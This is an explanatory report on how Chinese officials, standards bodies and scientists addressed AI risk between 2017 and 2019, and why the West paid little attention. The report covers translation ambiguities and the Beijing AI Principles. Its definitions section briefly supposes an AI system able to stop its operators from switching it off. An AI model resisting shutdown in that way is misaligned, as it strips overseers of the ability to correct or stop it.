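# Chinese statements of concern about AI risk before 2024 and why they drew little notice in the West

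## Who speaks about AI risk in China and how their words reach English readers

Between 2017 and 2023, Chinese leaders, ministries, advisory committees and scientists made many public statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Most dealt with privacy, fairness, online content or a general wish that AI stay "controllable". A smaller number of authors warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control, and in 2023 several Chinese scientists signed warnings about human extinction. Yet much English-language debate in those years was based on the assumption that China would dismiss such dangers. Specialists were more careful but also unsure. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he wrote that for most of the preceding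 five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of extreme risks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, rather than one narrow task such as playing Go. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing something they do not want. A system that can plan better than its operators might also be able to prevent them from switching it off. AI scientists in China and elsewhere disagree about how likely loss of control is and how soon it could happen.

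Whether China can be said to worry about AI risk depends a good deal on which of three kinds of statement one counts. The example after each kind is invented.

- General AI ethics statements concern privacy, fairness, reliability or jobs and do not mention losing control of AI. "Companies must protect users' data and keep their algorithms free of discrimination."
- Human-control statements demand that people stay in charge of AI, without calling advanced AI a possible catastrophe. "Humans must always be able to switch an AI system off."
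- Advanced-AI risk statements name AGI, superintelligence, loss of control or extinction as a danger. "An AGI that improves itself could escape our control and end human civilisation."

Statements about human control are hard to interpret. Someone may demand an off-switch because they fear superintelligence, or because they want to establish who is legally liable when a self-driving car crashes. In 2021 a committee that advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued ethical norms for AI. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that the committee asked for humans to keep control over AI and to bear ultimate responsibility for it. The request about responsibility fits a concern with legal liability at least as well as a fear of superintelligence.

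### Who ranks where

*China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading guide for newcomers, advises caution with any sentence of the form "China does X", since even the party-state is a collection of bodies with plans of their own. In rough order of authority, the main speakers on AI are these:

| Speaker | Typical texts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo, the Communist Party's Central Committee | Speeches, decisions of party plenums | Set the direction for everyone below |
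| State Council (roughly, the cabinet) | National plans, such as the AI development plan of 2017 | Guides the ministries |
| Ministries and regulators, such as MOST and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulations | Often binding on companies |
| Expert committees of ministries | Principles and ethical norms | Soft law: guidance without penalties |
| Standards bodies and government think tanks | Technical standards, white papers | Mostly voluntary or advisory |
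| State-backed institutes, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Principles, conferences | No legal force |
| Individual scientists, including academicians (members of the national academies) | Papers, lectures, signatures | Personal views, weighted by the posts they hold |

In 2012 a committee of nine led China, and the system treated one leader's words as less authoritative than a document approved by committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012). Xi took office later that year, and Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* now puts him personally at the centre of high-level decisions. Committee documents still matter a great deal. In *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety, ranks the documents of party plenums among the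 most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks.

On AI, though, Xi has mostly left the details to others. In a 2018 speech he called for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", in Sheehan's rendering, and policymakers took that as a goal whose details they had to work out. Sheehan found no sign that Xi directed the AI regulations that followed, and could often trace their provisions to think tanks or academics. Readers can therefore learn from a phrase of Xi's what lower officials may not contradict, but much less about what those officials will do.

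Further down, ministries compete. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which mainly controls online content, led work on the first binding rules, on recommendation algorithms (2021) and synthetic media (2022). The committee that asked for human control in 2021 advised the Ministry of Science and Technology, which co-signed neither set of rules. Sheehan cautions that the committee's norms did not necessarily represent the views of the party leadership.

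Two Chinese speakers addressed the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023. Ambassador Zhang Jun spoke for the government and asked for human control. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of seven experts on the MOST committee, spoke as an academic. It was Zeng who raised human extinction, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

### Why academics carry weight

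A professor's warning about AI often matters more in China than an American reader might assume. Sheehan argues that technology executives dominate the American debate on AI policy, whereas Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as they develop policy. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, for instance, chairs the MOST committee. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a major AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a Politburo "collective study session" on AI. In these sessions, an outside academic or government expert leads the party's top officials through a chosen topic. CSIS, another Washington think tank, treats the sessions as important signals.

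Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes how China makes AI regulations as a funnel with four layers. Something changes in the economy or in technology; party ideology defines what kind of problem it is; scholars, journalists and companies debate remedies in a "world of ideas"; and the bureaucracies turn some of those remedies into rules. Sheehan says the world of ideas is often the most consequential layer. In 2020, for example, a magazine article drew on the work of Chinese labour sociologists to describe how delivery apps exploited and endangered their riders. A public outcry followed, and within a year regulators had written protections for such workers into the rules on recommendation algorithms.

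Companies also influence regulation. Tencent, the technology group, got regulators to say "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". Scholars work within political limits. Few will argue against the party's ideology, and a subject like Taiwan leaves almost no room for debate, but AI regulation was new and technical enough to leave a fair amount. A published warning from a senior scientist is therefore good evidence that the subject was permissible and that someone with access to officials took it seriously, but weak evidence that the leadership agreed.

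### Anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful results such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of AI systems against attack. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean either of these, or the security of the political order.

A white paper on AI *anquan*, which DigiChina translated in 2019, gives an idea of how much the term covers. It came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The paper lists network vulnerabilities, leaks of private data, black-box algorithms, unemployment and threats to the political system. It also recommends making AI more consistent with human values, which sounds much like AI safety in the Western sense. The translators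 called it the "AI Security White Paper", so anyone searching in English for Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily have missed it.

Translators have no fixed rule for choosing between "safety" and "security". In October 2023 TC260, the national standards committee for information security, published a draft standard for generative AI with an English title that used the word "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University instead translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), because it judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. For a draft of China's AI law, CSET chose between the two words case by case. Sheehan and Concordia AI write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear from context.

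In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville concludes that *anquan* in Chinese AI policy puts the political security of the regime first. He examines standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list, and sample questions marketed alongside the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. This evidence is strong for rules on public chatbots, but it does not settle what a computer scientist means by *anquan* in a paper on AGI.

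Context is a better guide to the meaning of *anquan* than a dictionary. When a party plenum called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, Sheehan noticed that the clause appeared in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while generated content was covered in a separate section. Sheehan inferred that the party meant large-scale threats to public safety. *Kekong* (可控), "controllable", also has to be read in context, since officials apply it to a machine's behaviour, to national control over a technology's supply and to social effects.

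### The routes into English

Most Chinese AI researchers can read English, and major Western research appears in Chinese almost at once. The reverse is not true, as Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, observed in remarks reproduced in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019). A few small operations have done much of the work of making Chinese writing available in English.

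DigiChina, now at Stanford University, has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017. It received a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, whose staff complained that international discussion of Chinese AI policy often took place "in a vacuum". CSET translates standards, draft laws and similar documents, usually with notes on disputed terms. Ding's weekly newsletter, ChinAI, had reached 48 issues by April 2019 and draws on a wider range of material, such as articles, blog posts and white papers. Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that the week's translation is usually something he really enjoyed reading. In 2023, Concordia AI began its English newsletter and opened a website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, with translated writings on AI risk by leading Chinese thinkers. Concordia AI says it takes no government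 money, but it exists to promote international cooperation on AI safety and so has a reason to look for signs of Chinese concern.

Translation speed varied widely. By 2023, translations of important policy documents often appeared within days, according to Sheehan. CSET took four weeks to translate the TC260 draft. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* gives a translation date of October 2025 for a set of national guidelines on AI standards published in July 2024. A document's authority did not guarantee a translation. Sheehan's July 2023 table of notable AI governance documents includes two from the party's Central Committee. One had only a partial English version and the other had none, while every text in the table from a lesser body had a full one.

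Scientists' essays had no regular route of this kind. Before Concordia AI launched its website, a Chinese professor's article about AGI reached English readers if the professor wrote it in English or if someone like Ding happened to choose it. In October 2023, Concordia AI's staff wrote in a summary, reposted as *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, that international understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety "remains limited". They knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field.

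### The Western assumption in 2023

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued the pessimistic view of China at length in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs on 30 May 2023. Their phrase "China's blithe attitude toward technological risk" became better known than the reasoning behind it. They wrote about accidents such as crashed markets, new pathogens and cyberattacks that spread beyond their targets, and held that this danger was most severe in China. They set aside the most extreme fears about superhuman AI.

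Drexel and Kelley began with public attitudes, citing an Ipsos survey published in 2022 in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. They attributed this optimism to censorship. The state hides disasters or plays them down, they argued, so the public cannot demand reform and officials do not have to learn. They called this "disaster amnesia" and cited the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the Wenzhou train collision of 2011. They also argued that China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 encourages risk-taking, because a challenger usually accepts more risk than an incumbent. Finally, they said party officials have an incentive to suppress news of disasters, as officials did for about four months during the SARS outbreak that began in 2002.

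Drexel and Kelley also responded to the objections that China regulates AI and that it trails the United States. They argued that much of China's AI legislation serves to keep companies subservient and information under control, and that developers can copy advanced models and strip out the safety features.

This argument is serious, but it is mostly an inference from how the Chinese state has handled other things, and the evidence about AI itself is thinner. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think AGI dangerous. Concordia AI's 2023 summary mentions a survey, one of few, in which the Chinese public and AI scholars saw existential risks in AGI and wanted it built anyway. The article does not discuss any Chinese scientist's warning about AI, but an argument based on the state's conduct does not have to, because no number of statements would refute it if that conduct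 stayed the same.

In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe Webster, editor of the China-Russia Report, asked Drexel and Kelley that August whether any voices in China were warning about AI. Kelley answered that there were relatively few, and asked of Beijing's support for international standards, "Is it all for show?" Drexel knew of a roundup by Ding of Chinese writing on AI safety, and of the Chinese signatures on that year's open letters, but thought the writers in the roundup "somewhat peripheral" and their influence unclear. "Peripheral" would be an odd word for Gao Wen, but Drexel's point about unclear influence is harder to dispute.

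On the Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng recalled that other "influential voices" in 2023 went further, treating AI as a zero-sum contest and arguing that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Ng did not name them, and part of Concordia AI's work is arguing the opposite.

News coverage could repeat the assumption alongside evidence against it. On the day the Foreign Affairs article appeared, Xi chaired a party meeting that called for better security governance of AI, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The Associated Press covered all three the next day in *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). The reporters described the extinction statement as a warning by scientists and industry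 leaders "in the U.S.", although Zeng Yi also signed it that month. They ended the story with Drexel and Kelley's line about China's blithe attitude.

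## "Safe, reliable and controllable" in state documents, 2017 to 2019

Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable". The State Council had used almost the same words fifteen months earlier in its plan for developing AI, and variants appear in papers from think tanks and standards committees under the ministries. The phrase is very short and gets nearly all of its meaning from the sentences around it, so its use by Xi and the State Council does not by itself show that China took the dangers of AI seriously.

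### The 2017 plan

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 is mainly about catching up with the leading countries and then overtaking them. The State Council wanted China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The passages on risk, counted generously, fill about a twentieth of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which is about 89,000 characters long.

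The phrase comes in the opening survey of China's situation, after paragraphs on international competition, economic growth and public services. The State Council wrote that AI might change the structure of employment, upset legal and social theories, violate personal privacy and create problems for international relations. Officials should therefore attend to "potential safety risks and challenges" while "vigorously developing AI", and should "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". "Controllable" here describes the development of AI, and the dangers listed are social and political, with no mention of machines disobeying their operators.

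A few pages later, the State Council said that theory should lead, that China should occupy the "technological commanding heights", and that applications should be "secure and controllable". The four translators used "secure" here for *anquan*, the same word they had just translated as "safe". Either translation is defensible in both places, but someone reading only the English would not know that the two passages share a term.

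The longest treatment of risk is a paragraph near the end, on a system for supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*. It begins with research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term, so that AI would stay within the sphere of the "secure and controllable". Several of the measures that follow would be useful to anyone worried about very capable AI, whatever the State Council had in mind:

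- holding designers accountable and supervising an algorithm from its design to its use;
- evaluating how complex, uncertain and interpretable a system is;
- developing systematic methods and indicators for testing.

The plan also gave a date. By 2025 China was to have formed "AI security assessment and control capabilities".

In the plan's passage on law and ethics, the State Council promised that China would study "robot alienation" as a major problem common to all countries. "Alienation" is a Marxist term for people's own creations coming to confront them as a foreign power, so the expression may refer to robots that turn against their makers, or equally to people who feel estranged in a society full of robots. The plan does not define it, and the rest of the sentence is about cooperation on international rules. The expression is the closest the plan comes to a statement about advanced-AI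 risk, but it is too vague to count as one.

The plan's research goals include combined human-machine systems whose "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels". This was an obvious place to mention any fear of superintelligence, but the State Council presented such systems as a breakthrough to aim for, and none of the risk passages refers to them.

### Xi's sentence in 2018

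Xinhua, the state news agency, published a long account of the Politburo's study session on 31 October 2018, and DigiChina translated it within five days. Official media gave much less detail in English. Xi spoke mostly about growth and technological strength. He said AI would have a "lead goose" effect, pulling other industries along, and that scientists should charge bravely into the "no man's land" beyond the current frontier. He also wanted AI used in hospitals, schools, housing, transport and government offices.

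The sentence on risk comes near the end of the account and takes up 35 of about a thousand words in English. In it, Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, to safeguard "the interests of the people and national security", and to ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". Just before this, he recommended AI for public security, environmental work and social governance. Just after it, he asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and moral principles to ensure AI's "healthy development".

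The wording has changed slightly since 2017 and now requires AI itself, rather than its development, to be controllable. The change may reflect a growing interest in how machines behave, or a speechwriter may simply have shortened the phrase. Nothing else in the account helps to decide between these explanations.

Xi's use of "controllable" seems more likely to reflect a worry about national security than about self-sufficiency, though the word often refers to self-sufficiency in Chinese technology policy. He had already demanded separately that China keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and his sentence on risk mentions the people and national security rather than supply. But "national security" is itself a broad term in Chinese politics, and Xi gave no example of a risk.

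Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo that afternoon, might have given some. Xinhua reported only that Gao "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions". Gao later co-wrote a paper on catastrophic risk from AGI, but it doesn't show what the Politburo heard in 2018.

Observers abroad mostly took the session to be about power and self-reliance. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, left the sentence on risk out of its report, *Develop and control*. The "control" in the headline meant firm national control of core technologies, and a Beijing commentator, Zhang Lifan, told the paper that Xi's remarks reflected a belief in "self-reliance". Gregory Allen, writing three months later for CNAS (2019), the Center for a New American Security, cited the session as evidence that Xi wanted global leadership in AI and less dependence on imported technology. The Jamestown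 Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, still described the session as the moment when Xi put the 2017 plan into operation and defined frontier breakthroughs as "a lever of national power".

These readings fairly reflect what Xi spent most of the speech on. But someone who followed the session through English-language reporting could easily have missed that he mentioned risk at all.

### Controllable machines, chips and effects

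In English, "controllable AI" suggests a machine that does what its operators intend and stops when told to. Chinese officials can use *kekong* ("controllable") in that sense, but they also call a technology controllable when China can supply it for itself, so that no foreign government can cut it off. When they speak of keeping a technology's effects controllable, they mean that the state can manage those effects, for instance by retraining workers before too many lose their jobs.

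Before the AI plan, foreign technology companies already knew "controllable" as a term about who supplied the technology. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use more "secure and controllable" information technology. In early 2015 American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, protested to the Chinese leadership that such rules would shut out foreign suppliers, and the regulator suspended its detailed guidelines that spring. After that dispute, foreign executives would have had good reason to read "secure and controllable AI" as a warning about market access.

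These meanings appear together in the AI white paper from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. A Chinese book on AI security, *人工智能安全(精装版)*, dates the original to 18 September 2018, six weeks before Xi spoke, so the researchers were not simply elaborating on his remarks.

The first recommendation in the excerpts that DigiChina translated is about supply. It describes China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, "heavy on applications, light on foundations", and calls for the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, partly through domestic research and partly by absorbing foreign technology. This was meant to solve the "stranglehold" problem, meaning that other countries could cut off China's supply of parts it could not make itself. "Controllable" here refers to control over supply, so a Chinese chip that fully met this demand could still run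 an AI system that nobody could control.

The researchers also recommended that regulators keep the impact of new technology on industry and society "within the controllable range". Here *kekong* ("controllable") describes the technology's effects. In the same sentence, the researchers asked for companies to have "space to mature", so they wanted regulators to limit disruption but tolerate some of it.

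The advice about human values appears in a passage on ethics, next to a call to avoid "an AI arms race between countries", and does not use the word *kekong* ("controllable"). The researchers evidently knew some of the foreign debate, since their short history of the subject runs from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the Asilomar principles of 2017. These 23 principles for beneficial AI came out of a conference in California and had the support of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They include value alignment, human control and the avoidance of an arms race.

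These researchers, however, treated AGI as a benefit rather than a threat. In their last recommendation, they hoped that international cooperation would make AI more robust, reduce discrimination by algorithms and help the field move "from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence".

Control over supply remained a prominent meaning of "controllable" long afterwards. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2025 Politburo session on AI quotes Xi's call for an "independent/indigenous and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. The Chinese phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), in which *zizhu* ("independent/indigenous") makes it clear that "controllable" refers to supply. The phrase used in 2017 and 2018 is ambiguous because it doesn't include *zizhu*.

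### Two standards papers that came closer

The most interesting passages on technical safety come from much lower-ranking bodies. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on AI standards. More than 30 academic and industry organisations worked on it, with guidance from the government's Standardization Administration.

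In the safety section, as excerpted by DigiChina, CESI wrote that a running AI system makes decisions without further instructions from a controller, and that these decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity". It added that designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict the risks of their own products. CESI argued that AI is harder to contain than nuclear technology, because people with the right skills can build it anywhere without expensive infrastructure, and because nobody can easily track how programs spread. It said regulators would have to find another approach if existing methods of control did not work.

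CESI argued that an AI system's results depend on its initial settings, so its design goals should be "consistent with the interests, ethics, and morals of most humans". It reasoned that an algorithm could then still make fairly safe decisions in an unfamiliar environment. This describes what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem, the problem of making a system's goals match what people want, which includes the risk that a system may behave well in the conditions its designers foresaw and badly elsewhere. CESI also mentioned the hazards of several AI systems working together, though only in a sentence on transparency.

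In the classification used here, CESI's passage falls somewhere between a human-control statement and an advanced-AI risk statement, because it raises consequences for humanity but mentions neither AGI nor loss of control. CESI did not explain how to give a machine the right goals or describe machines more capable than people, and it moved almost immediately to legal liability and the need for common international rules.

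The discussion of AI safety was also very short, taking up about one page out of more than fifty, according to the contents list in CESI's *Artificial intelligence standardization white paper* (2018). Most of the rest surveys technologies, markets and standards bodies. Jeffrey Ding, who translated excerpts for DigiChina, chose some of "the most interesting parts", including all of the section on safety, ethics and privacy. As a result, the paper looked more concerned with safety in the English excerpts than in the full Chinese text.

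Nearly two years later TC260, the information security standards committee, covered the subject at greater length in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. The white paper lists Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba among its institutional authors, as well as IBM's Chinese subsidiary. The preface opens with Xi's remarks from the Politburo session, translated this time as "the security, reliability, and control of artificial intelligence". The committee evidently read Xi's general instruction as a reason to write detailed standards, or found it useful to present the work that way.

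Most of the rest of the document covers fairly ordinary security problems with AI systems. An attacker might alter a road sign slightly so that a car's software misreads it, corrupt the data a system learns from, or steal a trained model by sending it many queries. Other sections cover privacy, biased algorithms and flaws in open-source software. But TC260 also described dangers that don't involve an attacker. It wrote that AI systems often work in complex environments where engineers cannot test every possible state, and that they may meet situations nobody considered during design. A system that keeps learning after its release may be hard to predict, because much of its behaviour comes from learning that nobody supervises.

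Concordia AI cited a different passage of the white paper in its October 2023 report on AI safety in China, describing it as a concern that "autonomy" in algorithms can lead to "self-improvement". In writing on AI risk, self-improvement usually means that a system redesigns itself to become more capable, perhaps repeatedly, until people can no longer keep up. If TC260 had warned of that in 2019, the paper would be a surprisingly early statement about advanced-AI risk from a national standards body.

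The translated passage does not support this reading. It comes from a discussion of "black boxes", systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. TC260 explained that the autonomy of "today's weak AI" mainly means that intelligent behaviour organises itself, and that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from large amounts of unlabelled data without a programmer's intervention. This loosely describes ordinary machine learning, and the passage does not use the term "self-improvement". Another translator might choose a stronger word than "evolve", but the passage would still be about why a neural network's results are hard to explain, and TC260 explicitly limited the point to the weak AI of the day.

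The committee thought AGI was a long way off. It defined AGI as self-aware AI that reaches the human level, called general intelligence "still in its infancy", and judged that deep learning would not lead to it. It listed value alignment and human control among the Asilomar principles, but its own principles were human well-being, clear responsibility for designers and operators, and different standards for different levels of AI capability.

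TC260 also formally defined "controllability", which Xi and the State Council had not done. It meant "the ability to control AI assets", so that nobody abuses AI intentionally or unintentionally. Controllability included predictability and verifiability, which requires keeping records and being able to test that a model works. This definition is close to the idea of a machine people can control, but it emphasizes what people might do with the machine. The committee concluded that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity".

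AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the paper's closing recommendations separately as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024). In them, TC260 called for a catalogue of "highly dangerous AI security risks" and an early-warning mechanism for them "as soon as possible". It did not say which risks belonged in the catalogue, beyond technologies and products that might create "high-impact security issues", so the wording alone does not show that it was planning for catastrophe. TC260 next addressed supply chains, proposing procurement requirements for AI in telecommunications, energy, transport, power and finance. Here it returned to the older concern with who supplies the technology, although most of the paper is about how the technology fails.

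None of this was yet a binding standard. TC260 noted that China had no official security standards for AI in general, only for particular uses like fingerprint and iris recognition. The products it proposed to deal with first included smart speakers, customer-service systems and door locks.

The same committee later published an AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, that explicitly included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that a second version a year later reflected growing concern about loss of control over AI. These later documents are not evidence that the 2019 paper expressed the same concern.

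### What a careful reader could infer in 2019

Most of this evidence was available in English at the time. The English dates below are for DigiChina's translations, except for the TC260 paper, which CSET translated.

| Text | Chinese original | First of these English versions |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan | 20 July 2017 | 1 August 2017 |
| CESI white paper | 24 January 2018 | 20 June 2018 (excerpts) |
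| CAICT white paper | 18 September 2018 | 21 February 2019 (excerpts) |
| Account of Xi's Politburo session | 31 October 2018 | 5 November 2018 |
| TC260 white paper | 1 November 2019 | 14 May 2020 |

The date given for the TC260 original is the day CESI put the paper on its website. SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, gives the official release date as 27 December 2019. Its English notice of the paper appeared in February 2020, so a reader in 2019 would not have had the most technical of the five texts. How far such delays explain the lack of Western notice is a separate question, but they hardly apply to the plan or to Xi's remarks.

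A careful reader of the other four texts could have learned that China's leaders acknowledged risks in AI and had told officials to prevent them, and that experts working under a ministry had written about machines with unforeseen consequences for humanity and asked for design goals that fit human interests. Chinese institutions had some idea of technical AI safety by January 2018 at the latest, and evidence of this was available in English from June that year.

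It is much harder to show that the leaders shared the experts' concerns. Xi and the State Council used a phrase that could cover those concerns, but it could also cover worries about foreign chips, leaked secrets or unemployment. Nothing in the 2017 plan or the account of Xi's session shows that the leaders had read CESI's page on safety or would have agreed with it, so a reader who took Xi's word "controllable" to refer to the danger CESI described would have been guessing.

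In 2024, Sheehan judged from the context that senior leaders who used the phrase had been thinking of national security and of China's sovereignty over the technology, and not of whether AI systems were safe in a technical sense. This seems the most likely reading of Xi's sentence in 2018. It fits the 2017 plan a little less well. The State Council put national security first in its paragraph on supervision, but it named social ethics as the long-term concern, and the phrase itself follows a list that includes jobs and privacy. Much of what the State Council wanted to control was AI's effect on Chinese society, which is a separate concern from sovereignty and technical safety.

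That adjustment does not make the phrase better evidence of fear about advanced AI, nor does it make it evidence of indifference. The leaders' two texts do not discuss what might happen if people built machines more capable than themselves and then lost control of them. They also do not dismiss such fears as foolish or suggest that China should accept a risk of catastrophe in order to win.

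## The Beijing AI Principles and the national governance principles of 2019

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) connected superintelligence with danger, which Xi and the State Council had not done. The academy, which is backed by the science ministry and the Beijing city government, published 15 principles for AI, the last of which calls for research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Three weeks later the science ministry's expert committee issued eight principles, including a milder version of the same request. Both texts were available in English within days, and Western readers discussed the Beijing principles, but mostly for their promises about privacy.

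### Who wrote and endorsed the Beijing principles

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published on 25 May 2019. Zeng knew the foreign literature well. In 2018 Zeng and two colleagues had published *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, part of a project that collects and compares AI principles from around the world. Zeng also belongs to the MOST committee and, according to *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), to expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

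BAAI named five organisations that endorsed the principles on the day: Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Automation and Computing Technology), and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance, or AITISA. The list ends in "etc." and names no company. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, China's big three internet companies, appear only indirectly, through the alliance, which Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) described a day later as "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent".

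Reports gave the companies a larger role as the news spread. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* reported that the three companies had themselves endorsed the principles, as did TechNode, an English-language site about Chinese technology. MIT Technology Review, excerpted at length in Finadium's *MIT TR*, wrote that BAAI had developed the principles with them. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, published later on the German trade fair's news page, reported that they had helped to draft the principles.

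Company staff may well have helped. Baidu's chief executive talked about the firm's AI principles in 2018, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, records that the heads of Baidu and Tencent both submitted proposals for AI ethics rules during China's annual legislative meetings in March 2019. But the only commitment BAAI lists is from an alliance the companies belonged to, which binds the companies themselves to very little.

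Some readers also took "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government. A user of the forum GreaterWrong pointed out, in a comment headed *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, that it meant a group of institutes and companies that mostly happened to be in the city. TechNode thought the science ministry had "very likely" approved the text, which is plausible for an institute with the ministry's backing. But approving a text for publication falls well short of adopting it as policy.

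### What the 15 principles ask for

The drafters put seven principles under research and development, three under use and five under governance. By kind of statement, they divide like this:

| Group | General AI ethics | Human control | Advanced-AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share | Control Risks | – |
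| Use | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training | – | – |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation | – | Long-term Planning |

Most of the content of the Beijing AI Principles was common to AI ethics documents everywhere by 2019. The principles say that developers should benefit all mankind, reduce discrimination and avoid monopolies over data. Users should have enough training to use a system as intended, and people affected by a system should be able to withdraw their data if something unexpected happens. The principles also call for caution about applications with "huge impacts on human employment", and for rules that keep pace with AI without hindering its proper use.

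A few placements in the table are debatable. "For Humanity" says research should "conform to human values", which an AI safety researcher might read as a reference to alignment, but the rest of the principle is about privacy, dignity, rights and what people use AI for.

"Control Risks" calls on developers to keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems". The word "controllability" is less ambiguous here than in Xi's sentence of 2018, because it describes AI systems and appears in a list of engineering qualities, so it is hard to read as a demand for Chinese chips. The official English version also separates the two meanings of *anquan*, which translators usually have to do themselves: it uses "security" for data, "safety and security" for the AI system, and "safety" for the environment around it. But the principle is a weak statement about human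 control, because it does not say that people must always be able to overrule or stop a machine, and an engineer could apply all of it to a delivery robot.

In "Harmony and Cooperation", the drafters call for a global system of AI governance, partly to "avoid malicious AI race". They don't say why a race would be bad or who might be racing. The usual argument is that a developer who fears being overtaken will spend less time on safety. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), which Zeng co-wrote, makes this argument explicitly about both states and companies. "Malicious" is an odd word for a race and may be a poor translation. greentfrapp compared the English and Chinese texts in *Beijing's AI Principles* (June 2019) and found some mistranslations, but no significant difference in meaning.

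The appeal against racing is also in tension with the State Council's aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The two are compatible if countries compete on products and cooperate on safety, but the Beijing AI Principles do not specify where competition should stop.

"Long-term Planning" is two sentences long. The first encourages ongoing study of the "potential risks" of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. The second says people should consider "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature". This counts as a statement about advanced-AI risk because it names AGI and superintelligence and says they may carry risks.

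The statement is still cautious. The clause calls the risks "potential" and does not describe any of them. A reader who had never heard of loss of control would not learn about it here, and might think superintelligence posed the same sort of risks as augmented intelligence, which usually means AI that assists people. The clause also calls only for research, which would not slow down a laboratory trying to build AGI.

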